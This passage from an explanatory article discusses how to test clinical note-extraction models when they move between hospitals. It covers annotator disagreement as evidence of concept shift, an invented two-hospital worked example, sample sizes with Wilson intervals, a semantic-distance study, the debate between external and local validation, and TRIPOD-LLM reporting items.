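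The direction of the annotators' disagreements is more informative than their number. Suppose the annotators label 200 notes, agree that 60 are positive and 118 are negative, and disagree about 22. If each labels 11 of the 22 positive, they probably made occasional mistakes or found those notes ambiguous. If A's annotator labels 20 of them positive and B's labels only the other 2 positive, the hospitals probably use different rules. Kappa is 0.76 in both cases, so a paper that reports only kappa leaves out the evidence of concept shift.

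Even a lopsided split could come from one strict annotator rather than a hospital's rule. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, in which differences between clinicians accounted for about 20% of the variation in whether patients were recorded as using hormonal therapy. A later survey found that the clinicians disagreed about what hormonal therapy meant. Using two annotators from each hospital would help distinguish an annotator's habits from the hospital's.

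In this invented example, each hospital tests on 1,000 notes. The common definition counts any past or present embolism, as Hospital A always has, while Hospital B usually counts only current ones. Hospital B can now score Hospital A's model, unchanged, against labels from both definitions. It also trains a model on its own notes, using the common labels, and tests both models on notes that neither has seen.

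| | Cases | Notes flagged | Cases found | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's model at A | 100 | 110 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| A's model at B, local labels | 60 | 105 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| A's model at B, common labels | 100 | 105 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| B's own model at B, common labels | 100 | 106 | 88 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Scoring against the common labels recovers 0.21 of the 0.24 drop in F1, so most of the apparent failure comes from the rule about old clots. B's own model finds three more cases than A's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only the local labels, staff at Hospital B would see a model that is wrong about half of the notes it flags, and they might spend months adding local abbreviations.

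This comparison keeps the text constant and changes only the labels. That was not possible with the NVDRS researchers' ΔF1 or the exchange of models between Utrecht and Rotterdam, because each study had only one set of labels for its records.

Prevalence shift needs a separate check. At Hospital A, the model wrongly flagged 20 of 900 negative notes, a specificity of about 0.98. If Hospital B had 50 cases in 1,000 notes, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 45 correct flags and about 21 false alarms, a precision of 0.68. The lower prevalence alone could therefore explain an observed precision near 0.68 under the common labels, but a precision of 0.40 would need a further explanation.

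| Result at the new site | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Poor against local labels, good against common labels | Concept shift |
| Lower precision, but sensitivity and specificity hold | Prevalence shift |
| The imported model does worse than the local one on common labels | Covariate shift |
| Both models do poorly on common labels | The notes lack the evidence, or the task is harder there |

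These patterns can mislead if the local model was trained on too few notes, because it will then be weak and the imported model will look good by comparison. Several shifts can also occur together, so somebody should read the errors as well as count them.

A reader can sort a few dozen false alarms and missed cases by cause. In some, the evidence was in a document the model never received. In others, the model had the right passage but failed to interpret an abbreviation, attached a checklist mark to the wrong symptom or missed a negation. Some apparent errors will turn out to be mistakes in the labels. Counting each kind shows whether to fix the document feed, the model or the annotation guideline. The reader should also check some notes where the model and the labels agree, since the NVDRS review found wrong codes there too.

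If more than one hospital takes part, the results and number of cases should be reported separately for each. Van Calster and colleagues give an example from ovarian cancer models tested at 17 centres. Tumours were malignant in 26% of patients at specialist oncology centres and 10% elsewhere. Depending on the model, the AUC was 0.90 to 0.95 at the oncology centres but 0.85 to 0.93 at the others, a difference that a pooled result would have hidden.

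### How many notes does a test need?

The number of positive cases limits what a test can say about sensitivity, however many notes there are in total. If a model finds 45 of 50 cases, its observed sensitivity is 0.90, but its true sensitivity could be noticeably higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range. With p as the observed share, n as the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

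(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.90 and n = 50, the interval is (0.938 ± 0.092) / 1.077, or about 0.79 to 0.96. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples and high scores. If the model found all 50 cases, that formula would give an interval of zero width, wrongly implying certainty.

If 8% of notes are positive, a hospital has to label about 50 / 0.08 = 625 notes to find 50 cases. The table shows how slowly the interval narrows as the sample grows.

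| Positive cases | Notes to label at 8% prevalence | 95% interval for an observed sensitivity of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 250 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| 50 | 625 | 0.79 to 0.96 |
| 100 | 1,250 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 2,500 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

A random sample of 625 notes will contain 50 cases on average, but it may contain fewer. For a 95% chance of getting at least 50, the hospital should plan for about 780 notes. It will need still more if several notes come from the same patient, because those notes aren't independent evidence. These figures are for one hospital, so a test at four hospitals needs about four times as many notes.

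Many published tests are smaller. The studies that Kayira and colleagues reviewed had a median test set of 300 documents, which would contain 24 positive cases at 8% prevalence. A test that small could miss a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80.

Estimating the AUC precisely also requires a large sample. Steyerberg's *Validation in prediction research* calculates that if a model's true AUC is 0.80, a test with 100 events (positive cases) will usually give a result between 0.75 and 0.85, while 500 events narrow the range to 0.78 to 0.82. With 3 events among 10 patients, a model with a true AUC of 0.70 has a 6% chance of scoring a perfect 1.0. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. Riley's *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* advises against such rules and recommends calculating a sample size for the particular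 model and setting.

A hospital that cannot label so many notes can label a larger share of the notes the model flags than of those it doesn't, as the Florida housing project did, provided it weights the results to match the full collection. If it is comparing two models, it can test both on the same notes rather than on separate samples. Notes on which both models give the same answer don't affect the difference between their scores, so a smaller test may be enough to show which is better.

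### Can text similarity replace labels?

A measure that predicted accuracy from unlabelled text would save this work. Khambete, Su and colleagues tested one on the Boston intensive care database in *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance* (2020). They collected 2,955 sentences that named a disease from oncology, cardiology or pulmonology (lung medicine). Either a resident physician or a physician scientist labelled each sentence yes, no or maybe according to whether the patient had the disease.

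The researchers made seven training sets, covering each specialty alone, each pair and all three together. They fine-tuned SciBERT, a BERT-type model pretrained on scientific papers, on each set and tested every version on seven matching test sets. Models trained on one specialty had an average AUC of 0.92 on that specialty, 0.87 on mixtures that included it and 0.83 on specialties they had not been trained on.

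To measure how different the training and test sets were, they turned each sentence into 768 numbers, calculated the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between every training sentence and every test sentence, and took the median. AUC tended to be lower where this distance was greater. Distance accounted for 35% of the variation in AUC for "yes" sentences and 30% for "no" sentences, but almost none for "maybe". The 49 tests reused the same seven models and many of the same sentences, so this relationship is less certain than it would be with 49 independent tests.

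Even for "no" sentences, the measure could be badly wrong about how well a particular model would transfer. The oncology model had an AUC of 0.91 for "no" on pulmonology sentences, while the pulmonology model had only 0.68 on oncology sentences, even though the distances were almost identical (0.242 and 0.241). This is a basic problem with the method, because the distance between two collections is the same in both directions, but a model may transfer well in one direction and badly in the other, as happened between Utah and Pittsburgh.

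Khambete and colleagues acknowledge that the type of note may explain part of the result. About 68% of the oncology sentences came from discharge summaries, including all those in the oncology test set, while the other specialties' sentences came mostly from nursing notes and radiology reports. Khambete and colleagues also point out a flaw in using the median distance, which would be zero if 51% of the sentence pairs were identical and the other 49% were as different as possible.

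Even an improved distance measure could not detect concept shift, because it doesn't use the labels. Suppose Hospitals A and B had the same notes, but only A counted old clots. The distance between the hospitals would be no greater than the distance within either one, but a model that had learned A's rule perfectly would fail at B. In the earlier notation, the distance measure compares P(x) at the two sites but not P(y | x).

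Comparing a hospital's notes with the training data can help it plan the labelled test, but close similarity is no reason to skip the test. Earlier studies of asthma and breast cancer notes suggest that models lose less accuracy when hospitals use similar medical terms. A hospital could therefore start by labelling notes from the departments whose notes differ most from the training data, or ask the developer about templates unlike any in that data.

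### Is one external test enough?

Researchers disagree about how much weight an external test deserves. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that success on one or a few outside data sets does not prove that a model is safe and reliable everywhere. Researchers often choose those data sets because they are available, and companies then sell the model to very different hospitals. Many models also depend on how a hospital delivers care, so the paper questions how a readmission model could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

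They propose that each hospital test a model before using it and keep testing it afterwards. The hospital starts with its historical records. It then runs the model in silent mode, which means that staff record the model's answers on current patients without acting on them and later compare them with what happened. The hospital can fine-tune the model on these data and continue to monitor it. (It would need fresh data to test the fine-tuned version, or it would be marking the model on its own training examples.)

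Van Calster and colleagues agree with much of this. They argue that no prediction model is ever finally validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, and they too recommend a local study before use. But they conclude that researchers should do more external testing, at many sites. They question only some journals' requirement that every paper on a new model include one external validation, since developers could meet it by reporting a single favourable result.

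Youssef and colleagues show that external tests are insufficient, but their argument does not justify replacing them. A hospital choosing between two products can use results from ten other hospitals before labelling any of its own notes. A small hospital may need these results even more, because a local test might never be large enough to be very informative. If a condition occurs in 1 in 1,000 of its patients, it would have to review about 50,000 patients to find 50 cases.

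Repeated local tests also take more work for text extraction than for prediction. Later readmissions supply the labels for a readmission model, but someone has to annotate new notes each time a model that extracts past embolisms is tested.

A local test can miss concept shift if each hospital checks the model only against its own labels. If the hospitals also labeled a small shared sample in each round of testing, they would see where their labels differ.

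Predictive models are also harder to test once they are in use because staff act on their warnings, as Van Calster and colleagues describe. If a model correctly warns that a patient is likely to become violent and staff prevent it, the records will show a false alarm. The model will therefore seem less accurate when staff respond well, and retraining it on those records could teach it that such patients are safe. Silent mode avoids this because nobody acts on the warnings, but it can't continue once the hospital starts using them.

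*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* sensibly matches the test to the model's intended use. If a model will stay at one hospital, local tests on later records and a silent trial may establish that it performs well there, though a clinical trial may still be necessary if it will influence treatment. External tests are particularly important when developers want other institutions to use the model. A new record system, a revised coding manual or an updated language model is also a good reason to repeat a text model's local test, because each can change the results even if the patients stay the same.

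### What papers should report

Other hospitals can learn from a test only if its report describes the notes, labels and model in enough detail. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, provide a checklist of 19 main items, divided into 50 smaller ones. Some apply only to certain kinds of study. The items most relevant to a move between hospitals ask researchers to report:

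- the sources of the training, tuning and test data separately, with the dates of the oldest and newest text
- whether they cleaned and prepared the text in the same way for each institution
- the annotation guideline with examples, the annotators' backgrounds, the share of notes that more than one person labelled, and how well the annotators agreed
- the model's name, version and last training date, and the notes they used to develop the prompt
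- for studies that evaluate models on patient records, the characteristics and sample size of each data source, and the number of cases in each analysis

With these details, readers could answer many of the questions left open by the studies of language models. For example, they could see whether the annotators changed when accuracy dropped, or whether the researchers had also used the test notes to refine the prompt.

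TRIPOD-LLM is guidance for reporting, so a study can follow it without running an external test or reaching any particular score. Its item on performance calls for the measures chosen in advance, but not specifically for separate results from each site. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a related guideline, TRIPOD-Cluster, for studies that draw on several settings. A hospital can also ask the developer for each site's results.

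Published papers often leave out even basic details. Yang and colleagues found that 20 of the 28 radiology studies they reviewed did not report how well annotators agreed, so readers can't tell how much of the measured error came from the labels. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine and found that they frequently gave incomplete information about their data and often omitted details of their prompts.

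The dates help readers judge whether a language model could have trained on the test notes, as some may have done with the public Boston notes. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* raises the same concern about radiology research. A model is much less likely to have trained on unpublished notes from the intended site.
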